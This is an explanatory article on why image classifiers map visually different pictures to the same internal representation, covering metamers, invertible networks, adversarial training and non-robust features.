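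The search also did nothing to make the metamer look like another class. By contrast, feature matching that starts from a photograph produces images that people see as a different class "when tested informally", according to Feather and colleagues. They also found that networks about equally resistant to feature matching differed in how recognisable their metamers were. Results on metamers therefore cannot replace a controlled test of how people see the terrier that shares its activations with a goose.

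### How the starting image and the prior shape the result

The linear case shows why noise and a terrier lead to such different pictures. Suppose again that the network is a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and that $P$ extracts the row-space part of an image. The gradient of the squared mismatch is then a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, so each step changes only the row-space part of the image, and the null-space part of the starting image $s$ never changes. The search ends at

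$$x^* = Pr + (I - P)s$$

If $s$ is the terrier, the result is the familiar collision. If $s$ is noise, the result combines the goose's row-space part with the noise's null-space part. In both cases, the output is exactly the same as the goose's.

For a random matrix, $Pr$ contains the goose at, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of its original contrast, and the rest of $Pr$ looks like noise. The fraction is 2.6 per cent for 4,096 units and 154,587 pixel values, and 0.7 per cent for 1,000 logits and 150,528 pixel values, so people would see only noise. Trained networks are not random matrices, but the calculation shows that having far fewer units than pixel values can be enough to make a metamer unrecognisable.

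Instead of leaving the null-space part to the starting image, one can choose it deliberately. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, look for the natural-looking members of a pre-image by minimising

$$R_\alpha(x) + R_{TV}(x) + C\,\frac{\|F_k(x) - F_k(r)\|^2}{\|F_k(r)\|^2}$$

The term $R_\alpha$ discourages extreme pixel values, and $R_{TV}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Together they form an *image prior*, a rough description of what photographs are like. The constant $C$ sets how much the match counts relative to the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi justify the prior on the grounds that a classifier trained on photographs is in effect "unspecified" for any other kind of image. Their opening example shows four reconstructions of one photograph, all made from the same 1,000 numbers in the last layer of the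 VGG-M network. They conclude that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the image.

This is compatible with the metamer experiments because the two methods test different things. A natural pre-image shows what a photograph with these activations could look like, though some of its smoothness comes from the prior used to make it and not from the network. A metamer made from noise shows how little the activations alone guarantee about the picture.

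Feather and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding the same two penalties when they made metamers for an ordinary AlexNet. Twenty participants recognised the smoother metamers more often than those made without the penalties, but less often than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet and far less often than photographs. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest smoothing at the first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks, so the researchers had to use weaker smoothing at early stages.

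*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) studies *identically represented inputs*, its name for inputs with the same representation at a given layer. It notes that earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions about whether such inputs look alike to people. It adds an adversarial regulariser, which steers the search for these inputs towards ones that people would not find similar. With the regulariser, any network appears to share very little invariance with people, so the paper recommends comparing networks without one.

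In the linear case, an exact match fixes everything except the null-space part of the image, so the starting image, the image prior and the adversarial regulariser can affect only that part. A recognition score therefore depends on both the network and the search. We can use it to rank networks if the search is the same for all of them, but it does not measure what share of the images in a pre-image look like the original. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. They argue that uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks but could not account for the unrecognisable metamers, which exist however the search found them.

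### Whether other networks recognise the metamers

Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks in their study. For an ordinary ResNet-50, 28 other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers, and the same was true of metamers from self-supervised networks. Across 219 stages of the image networks, other networks' average recognition of a stage's metamers correlated strongly with people's recognition of them.

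Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. The noise in a ResNet-50's metamer affects other networks because they ignore different directions. If the task made this noise irrelevant, other networks trained for the same task would ignore it too and would recognise the metamer.

People might also have blind spots that differ from one person to the next. Researchers can't compute metamers for a person as they do for a network, because they would need access to the brain's responses and the connections that produce them. *MAME* instead uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues doubt that recognition systems must have such individual blind spots, because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

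If each network is insensitive to different changes in the image, matching several networks at once should allow less noise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with groups of three or four networks. Their search takes ten steps towards matching one network's activations, moves on to the next network, and repeats this cycle 4,000 times. They matched activations at about 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth.

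At the early stage, the metamers of every group were recognisable. At the late stage, metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, while those of a group of four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) remained recognisable. Metamers of a group of four vision transformers looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Metamers of adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but their recognition scores stayed low.

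Those scores come from classifiers, and Lukas and colleagues judged naturalness with nine automatic image measures, without asking people. They rely on the earlier finding that recognition by networks predicts recognition by people, but Feather and colleagues had shown this only for metamers of single networks. The larger number of constraints may also explain part of the gain. In the linear case, matching four networks combines the rows of four matrices, so up to four times as many directions in the picture have to agree with the photograph. The group metamers might therefore improve even if the networks shared no special invariances.

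### Matching features in adversarially trained networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested in 2016 that a sufficiently regular representation might not have the instabilities that adversarial noise exploits. Adversarial training has a large effect on feature matching. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against perturbations whose sum of squared pixel changes was limited. They changed one test photograph, $a$, to bring its 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer as close as possible to those of another, $r$. They used no image prior and, in the first experiment, did not limit the change. Most of the tests used Restricted ImageNet, which groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", but they report nearly identical results for the full ImageNet.

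With the ordinary network, the resulting picture often still looked like $a$, but with the adversarially trained network it took on the main visible features of $r$, whichever photograph the search started from. There, a search that starts from the terrier and matches the goose's activations would end with a picture of a goose. This would not be a collision, because the picture would have the same true label as the original goose image. Searches that started from random noise also produced pictures resembling $r$, even when $r$ belonged to a class absent from the training data.

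The difference between the two networks depends on which directions in the image their hidden units respond to, as in the earlier comparison of a random matrix with one that averages colours. Counting outputs and pixels cannot explain it, because both networks have the same number of hidden units.

Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the search with a limit on the total change to the starting photograph. In the ordinary network, they could consistently find images near $a$ with activations close to those of $r$. In the adversarially trained network, they could not match the activations closely until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, some recognisable features of $r$ appeared in the picture.

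Part of this follows from the purpose of the training. If the network labels every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the terrier "dog", then no image within that distance can have the goose's activations, because the network would label it "goose". This argument doesn't apply to images farther away, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the match failed there too. The training had evidently changed how the network represents images well outside the range it covered.

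The distances were measured, but the claim about what the pictures look like rests on printed examples. Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise metamers, though theirs were generated from noise. For all five adversarially trained networks they tested, people recognised the metamers significantly more often than those of an ordinary network. Control networks trained on random perturbations of the same size showed no such benefit. In every network, people still recognised metamers matched at late stages less often than photographs. They also chose from only 16 categories, which makes even badly distorted pictures seem easier to recognise than they are.

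Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the peculiar invariances of ordinary networks. If the training had replaced them with new peculiar ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers more often.

Greater resistance to adversarial examples does not by itself make a network's metamers more recognisable. Across 26 image networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mainly because the adversarially trained networks as a group scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public benchmark, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

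Two modified versions of AlexNet show that similarly robust models can differ in how recognisable their metamers are. LowpassAlexNet blurs its activations before reducing their resolution, so fine patterns do not turn into false coarse ones. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and is trained with added noise. The two were about equally robust to small perturbations, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. The gain was mainly at the intermediate stages, with little at the last ones.

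### Why one class's confidence can still stay fixed

Level Set Traversal produced pictures that resembled a chosen appearance image but that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 still assigned to the representation image's class with high confidence. This need not contradict the results above, because that method preserves one probability, while Engstrom and colleagues tried to match 2,048 activations. As the picture changes from goose to terrier, many units can start responding to the terrier as long as the score for "goose" stays far enough above the other scores. Comparing all 2,048 activations of the final picture with those of the goose photograph would test this directly.

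The size of the changes also fits both results. The pictures from Level Set Traversal differed from their appearance images by more than the differences covered in the network's training, and some showed traces of the representation image, much like the matches Engstrom and colleagues made under tight limits.

Adversarially trained networks may still have collisions even when feature matching fails to find them. Engstrom and colleagues followed the gradient from ordinary photographs and noise, and this search may have missed other images with the same activations. The adversarial regulariser in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* is evidence that such images exist, since it made every kind of network look poorly aligned with people. Adversarial training changes what a plain search typically finds and how much a photograph must be altered before its activations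 match the target's.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that training against norm-bounded perturbations can also cause invariance errors if the bound is large enough to include changes that alter the true label.

### Using matched inputs to compare two networks

Researchers can also use identically represented inputs to test whether two networks ignore the same things. A common way to compare networks is *model stitching*, which connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable layer that translates between their activations. The two original networks count as similar if the combined network's predictions agree with those of the second network.

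Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, show how ordinary stitching can mislead. They trained one ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures and another on copies in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. The second network relied on that pixel and did little better than chance without it. Ordinary stitching still gave the two networks high similarity scores in the deeper layers.

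For each training picture $x$, they then started from noise and searched for an input $x'$ with almost the same activations in the first network. They trained the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's output for $x'$. The layer receives nearly the same activations for $x$ and $x'$, so it can learn the correct output for $x$ only if the second network gives similar outputs for both. Otherwise it learns a wrong output for $x$, and agreement on ordinary test pictures falls. For the network that relied on the coloured pixel, agreement quickly fell to chance level.

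Ordinary stitching had also suggested that adversarially trained networks are similar to ordinary ones. Matched inputs showed clear differences, and two adversarially trained networks agreed more than any other pairing did. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same in VGG-16 and in vision transformers. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are, but the result is consistent with the finding that other networks recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily. Agreement also fell when they stitched together two ordinary ResNet-18s that differed only in their random initial weights, so part of what a network ignores depends on chance.

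## What the collisions show about discarded information

When a picture of a terrier has the same representation as a photograph of a goose, it is tempting to conclude that the network has discarded whatever distinguishes the two animals. The collision alone does not show this, because three different situations can produce it:

- *Absent*: the information is not in the representation, so no later layer could use it.
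- *Unread*: the network computes the information, but the classifier does not use it.
- *Overridden*: the classifier uses the information in ordinary photographs, but something else in the constructed image outweighs it.

Exact collisions at a hidden layer are the best evidence that information is absent from a representation. When Li and Short hid one digit inside a picture of another, the null-space part of the visible digit had no effect on the first layer, so no later layer could recover it. In the pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues made, a visible mark disappeared before the encoder received the picture. But in these cases only one component of the picture is absent. Li and Short's first layer still transmits enough of an ordinary digit to identify it almost every time, so they also had to replace the transmitted part of the visible digit.

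Metameric sampling, which combines the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another, concerns information that a network keeps but does not use for classification. In a fully invertible network, the full output keeps all the information in the input, but the predicted class depends only on the logits.

Feature matching in ordinary networks fits the third description best. If a network labelled the terrier photograph correctly before the search altered it, it must have been using something in the photograph. The match is also only approximate, so it can't prove that any information is missing, even from the matched layer.

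### A second classifier for the unread outputs

Jacobsen and colleagues measured how much class information the nuisance variables hold. They trained a fully invertible network on MNIST in the usual way, then trained a separate three-layer network, the *nuisance classifier*, to identify the digit from the nuisance variables alone. The nuisance classifier had a test error of 0.34 per cent, against 0.39 per cent for the original classifier, which used the ten logits. The difference is only five errors on MNIST's 10,000 test digits (34 against 39), too few to show which classifier is better. Of all these experiments, this one most directly measures the class information that the original classifier leaves unused.

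They did the same for the concentric spheres, where both classifiers labeled every test point correctly. In the plane where a point could move from the inner to the outer sphere without changing the original classifier's answer, the nuisance classifier's answer changed. The nuisance variables therefore contained the information the original classifier lacked there. The paper gives no such measurement for ImageNet.

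The nuisance variables are all but ten of the network's outputs, which makes the MNIST result less surprising. Similarly, anyone could still recognise a picture of a 7 after ten of its pixels were deleted.

A low error also doesn't prove that the nuisance variables hold any evidence of their own. Suppose one more coupling block at the end of the network added a large multiple of the ten logits to ten of the nuisance variables. The network would still be invertible and its logits would be the same, but a nuisance classifier could now read the answer from those ten variables. The metamers are evidence against this explanation, because they looked like the digit that supplied the nuisance variables even though the logits came from another digit. The nuisance variables in this network therefore seem to carry the visible shape of the digit, and not just a copy of the classifier's answer.

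### The same information in two places

According to information theory, a classifier can ignore the nuisance variables without losing accuracy, even though they identify the digit so well.

The entropy $H(y)$ measures uncertainty about the label $y$. For ten equally common digits it is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. The mutual information $I(y;z) = H(y) - H(y \mid z)$ is the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces that uncertainty. The full output of an invertible network determines the image $x$, so the logits $z_s$ and the nuisance variables $z_n$ together carry all the information about the label that the image does:

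$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s,z_n) = H(y) - H(y \mid z_s, z_n)$$

Subtracting and adding $H(y \mid z_s)$ gives

$$I(y;x) = \big[H(y) - H(y \mid z_s)\big] + \big[H(y \mid z_s) - H(y \mid z_s, z_n)\big]$$

which is the chain rule that Jacobsen and colleagues use:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

The last term is the information that the nuisance variables add once we know the logits. It can be zero even if the nuisance variables identify every digit on their own.

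The reported error rates show how close MNIST comes to this extreme. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain if some classifier predicts one of ten labels from $z$ with an error rate of $e$:

$$H(y \mid z) \le -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e\log_2 9$$

If we treat the test error as the true error rate, the logits leave at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about a digit's class, and so do the nuisance variables. Each therefore carries at least 3.27 of the 3.32 bits of class information. But once we know the logits, the nuisance variables can add at most 0.05 bits, so a classifier that ignores them loses almost no class information on digits like those in the training set.

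These amounts depend on the images as well as the network. Suppose we make metamers from random pairs of digits, and the visible digit always matches the one that supplied the nuisance variables. Across these images, the logits carry no information about the visible digit and the nuisance variables carry all 3.32 bits, although the network has not changed. A collision can therefore occur even when the logits contain practically all the class information in real digits.

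### What cross-entropy rewards

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the unread information to the standard training objective. For one image, the *cross-entropy loss* is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its average over the data can't fall below $H(y \mid z_s)$, so

$$I(y;z_s) \ge H(y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log p_y]$$

Lowering the loss raises this minimum. But once the logits identify the label of every training image, the loss can approach zero, and using another cue cannot reduce it much further. The objective rewards having enough information to pick the right class, with no extra reward for representing everything visible that depends on the class.

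An easy cue can prevent a network from learning a harder one by shrinking the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$. With ten classes, $p_y$ is around 0.1 early in training, so the derivative is about $-0.9$. If the easy cue has already raised $p_y$ to 0.999, the derivative is only $-0.001$, which leaves a very weak training signal for the harder cue.

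The argument applies best where a few cues are enough to classify the training data almost perfectly. In ImageNet photographs, a terrier's ears may be out of view or its outline hidden, so a network can lower its loss by using several cues. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise a network for using redundant cues either. The argument can explain why training allows a network to ignore a redundant cue, but not which cues a particular network will ignore.

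### A planted pixel and a planted texture

To test the argument, Jacobsen and colleagues made *shiftMNIST*, two versions of MNIST in which the training images contain a cue to the class besides the digit's shape. In one version, the position of a single pixel near the left edge indicates the class, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture, and the test images pair digits and textures at random.

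The networks made almost no errors on the training pictures. The table gives their errors on the changed test pictures.

| Planted cue | At test time | ResNet | Fully invertible RevNet | Fully invertible RevNet, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | removed | 73.80% | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Background texture | randomised | 87.83% | 73.71% | 59.99% |

When the planted pixel was missing, a network that had learned only that cue would get about 90 per cent of the test pictures wrong. The invertible network did considerably better, so it had learned something about the digits' shapes, although the perfect and very easy cue had weakened its use of them.

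The two versions test slightly different things. With the pixel gone, no planted cue points to the wrong answer, so a high error rate suggests the network never learned to use the shape well, although images without the pixel are also unusual for these networks, which might add errors. A random texture usually indicates the wrong class. The ResNet's 87.83 per cent error shows that its answers mostly followed the background, but the network might have recognised some of those digits on a plain background. In that case, the texture overrode shape information the network could use.

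The last column shows results for a different loss, *independence cross-entropy*, which adds a penalty for any class information that a nuisance classifier, trained at the same time, can extract from the nuisance variables. Compared with ordinary training of the same architecture, it lowered the error by 22 points when the pixel was missing and by 14 points for random textures. Jacobsen and colleagues highlight larger gains, of about 38 and 28 points, but these are measured against the ResNet and so also reflect a change of architecture.

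On ordinary MNIST, the new loss raised the nuisance classifier's test error from 0.34 to 27.70 per cent. By Fano's inequality, that error rate leaves at most 1.73 bits of uncertainty about the class, so the nuisance variables still carry at least 1.59 of the 3.32 bits of class information. The paper, however, interprets the higher error as the removal of most of this information, and its formal guarantee for the new loss assumes that none remains. The metamers still kept the digit that their logits indicated, so the loss had a large practical effect without meeting that assumption.

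### Drawing the photograph back from its logits

So far the logits may seem to contain little except the class. Several experiments show that for natural photographs they contain much more.

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) trained a second network to redraw photographs from AlexNet's activations. Training minimised the squared pixel error, so the best possible output is the average of all natural images that share the given activations. The redrawn pictures are therefore sharp only in the details that the activations determine. Even pictures redrawn from the 1,000 outputs of the last layer showed the right colours and the rough positions of objects.

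To test whether the second network's colours came only from the class, Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple. They could recover the colour from the last layer's outputs. When they removed the five largest outputs and redrew the picture from the other 995, the quality changed little, so most of the detail was in the small scores of classes that the network had not predicted. Their next paper on the subject, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), also found rich image information in AlexNet's class probabilities.

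Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, obtained more natural pictures by training a generator against a discriminator that scored both how real a picture looked and how well it matched the logits. The generator used a photograph's 1,000 logits and 120 random numbers to produce a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Its pictures generally preserved colour, texture and background, and often showed clearly what kind of object the photograph contained. They did not reliably preserve exact positions, the number of objects, or whether an animal faced left or right, and these details also changed when the researchers kept the logits fixed and drew new random numbers. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that positions and left–right orientation may have been lost because of data augmentation, in which the classifiers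 were trained on shifted and mirrored copies of images.

Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs made from the logits of an ordinary ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. They judged the adversarially trained network's version closer to the original in 76.5 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that the adversarially trained network's logits contain more of the photograph's visible detail. The smoother gradients that adversarial training gives cannot alone explain the advantage, because the generator does not use the classifier's gradients.

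The classifier does not necessarily use all the detail that a generator can recover. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but for the adversarially trained network it changed the reconstruction's contrast and sharpness. When Teterwak and colleagues brightened photographs, that network's logits shifted in the corresponding direction. The logits therefore contain information about brightness that the softmax removes when it converts them to probabilities.

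#### Why good reconstructions and collisions can coexist

A generator of this kind learns which photographs usually go with which logits. If natural photographs rarely share the same logits, the 1,000 logits can be enough to recover a great deal about a photograph. But an image constructed to produce a collision is not a natural photograph. If a constructed terrier has exactly the same logits as a goose, the generator receives the same input for both and can only draw a goose.

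Adversarial examples show a weaker form of this effect. After a small-perturbation attack on the ordinary ResNet-152, the reconstruction of a fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. But reconstructions of photographs that the networks misclassified without any attack were generally faithful. Teterwak and colleagues infer that ordinary mistakes come from badly placed decision boundaries rather than from representations that fail to distinguish the objects.

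The reconstructions do not exactly reproduce the logits of the original photographs. Among photographs that the ordinary network had classified correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class only 49.3 per cent of the time, and the adversarially trained network did so 54 per cent of the time. The experiments therefore show what people or a second network can learn about a natural photograph from its logits, but not what all the images with those logits look like.

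### Could sensitivity alone explain the collision?

In ordinary networks, the picture of the terrier is usually the original photograph plus a pattern too faint to notice. One can therefore object that the network has not discarded the information about the terrier. It may respond normally to the visible animal, but so strongly to the faint pattern that the second response outweighs the first.

A classifier with two inputs shows how this could happen. Let $v$ be a visible feature, equal to 1 for geese and $-1$ for terriers, and let $n$ be the strength of a faint pattern that is normally zero. The classifier computes

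$$s = v + 100\,n$$

and answers "goose" if $s$ is positive. A goose scores 1 and a terrier scores $-1$. If we add the pattern to the terrier at a strength of 0.02, the score becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, exactly the goose's score.

In this example the classifier uses the visible feature in every ordinary photograph. Starting from the goose, lowering $v$ by 2 and raising $n$ by 0.02 leaves the score the same, so the collision can be described as an invariance to that combined change. This does not imply that the classifier ignores either change on its own, because any smooth function with two inputs and one output allows some such trade-off.

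Changing the visible feature without adding the pattern distinguishes the two situations. In the spheres example where the classifier ignores the last coordinate, changing that coordinate alone never changes the output. In the two-input classifier, replacing the goose with an unaltered terrier does change the output, as it does in any ImageNet network that classifies both photographs correctly.

Several earlier results favour the objection. Salman and colleagues searched along directions in which the embedding changes unusually fast. Engstrom and colleagues used adversarially trained networks, which respond less to faint patterns, and had to change the image much more to get a close match. If excessive invariance were the whole explanation, reducing the network's sensitivity should not have increased the required change so much.

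#### How far invertible networks answer the objection

The printed metamers do not settle the question, because a metamer looks much like its appearance image and its output differs only in the logits. One could therefore describe an ImageNet metamer as the terrier photograph plus a slight alteration that changes all 1,000 logits, as in an ordinary network.

The nuisance classifier provides a better reply because it shows that, on MNIST, outputs the original classifier cannot use still contain class information, regardless of how strong the alteration that changed the logits was. The new loss also provides evidence. It made the nuisance variables less informative about the class, and the metamers then kept the class of their logits. Sensitivity alone would not obviously predict this, although the new loss may also have changed how sensitive the network is.

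The reply does not show that the original classifier ignored the shape of natural digits. Its logits had to depend on something in those digits for it to identify them, and the nuisance variables may contain another version of the same evidence. A metamer can replace the logits' evidence for the visible digit while leaving evidence in the nuisance variables that the classifier does not use.

The reply is also hard to extend to ordinary networks. A ResNet has no set of nuisance variables that, together with its logits, determines the image. The closest equivalent would be to train a second classifier on an early layer's activations and test it on feature-matched images. If it still labeled them "terrier", the class information would have survived to that layer and the later layers would have failed to use it. Sabour and colleagues' reconstructions from lower layers still resembled the appearance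 image, which suggests this outcome, but reconstructions are weaker evidence than a classifier's measured accuracy.

### Does the faint pattern contain goose features?

If a faint pattern affects the representation more than the visible terrier does, it matters whether the pattern has anything to do with geese. It might work because of chance details of one network's weights, or it might contain features that people cannot see but that occur more often in photographs of geese.

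Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations contain such features. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0$$

and robust if the correlation remains positive when an adversary changes each image slightly in the most harmful way:

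$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both help the network predict labels.

Researchers tested the idea with a training set made by feature matching. For each target picture in CIFAR-10, they chose a starting picture without regard to the target's class and changed it until its activations in an ordinary network's last hidden layer resembled the target's. They then gave the changed picture the target's label. The changed pictures tended to look like their starting pictures, so most labels seemed wrong to people. A new network trained only on the changed pictures nevertheless classified ordinary test pictures well.

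Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 81.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, compared with 94.1 per cent after training on the original data. The new network had therefore learned a good deal about real images from near-collisions. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the method worked when the new network had a different architecture from the one used in the matching, so the information in the pictures was not just about the first network's weights.

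Visible traces of the copied picture could have contributed to that accuracy. Two further training sets reduce this concern by using label attacks that make only small, limited changes to each picture. In the first, each picture received a random target class. In the second, every class had a fixed target, so the visible object was consistently paired with the wrong label. Networks trained on these sets correctly classified 63.3 and 43.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, respectively, when guessing would give 10 per cent. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent. The replication by Crawford and colleagues on CIFAR-10 gave 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

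These results support the third explanation for many faint-pattern collisions. The altered terrier image contains weak but real statistical evidence for the other class, and the network gives that evidence more weight than it gives to the visible animal. The results do not show that the network lacks information about terriers.

#### Useful to which networks?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature should help under more than one kind of training before we call it real. They made training sets with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and used them for ordinary supervised training and for three methods that learn without labels, by bringing altered copies of a picture together in the representation, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy of the features learned from each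 set by the accuracy after training on unmodified pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. That conclusion depends on counting a feature as "real" only if it is useful across different kinds of training. A method that fills in missing patches gains little from faint patterns, because they contribute little to the pixels it has to predict. Such patterns can still correlate with the class in natural photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiments require. But Li and colleagues' results do show that these patterns are much less generally useful than an animal's visible shape.

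#### Some perturbations teach a new network nothing

Crawford and colleagues separate attacks that use features of the data from *adversarial bugs*, which exploit a peculiarity of one trained network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the attack hardly affected the other copies, and a value near 1 means that it changed their output about as much as swapping a natural image of one class for one of the other would.

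The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures scored below 0.10. The blank cells are strengths for which they give no figure.

| Largest change per pixel value (grey levels) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | |
| 3 | 39.6% | |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | | 24.5% |
| 32 | | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, most attacks limited to one grey level were close to pure bugs, but at eight levels almost none were. Crawford and colleagues also made attacks designed not to affect the other copies. New networks trained on those pictures reached 11.3 per cent accuracy with random target classes and 7.8 per cent with fixed ones, which is close to chance. So the patterns in those pictures contained almost nothing that helps classify natural images.

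Sabour and colleagues usually limited changes to 10 grey levels, which in this table would put their images among those that use features of the data. The table may not apply to their images, however, because they matched whole activation vectors on ImageNet photographs, while Crawford and colleagues altered much smaller pictures to change the labels a network gave them. Other networks also seldom gave Sabour and colleagues' images the representation image's class. Crawford and colleagues' measure would count a large change towards any class, so an altered terrier could score near 1 even if the other copies called it a cat. Finding out whether the terrier's faint pattern contains features of geese in particular would require checking whether the other copies move towards "goose", or training a new network on such images and testing it on real geese.
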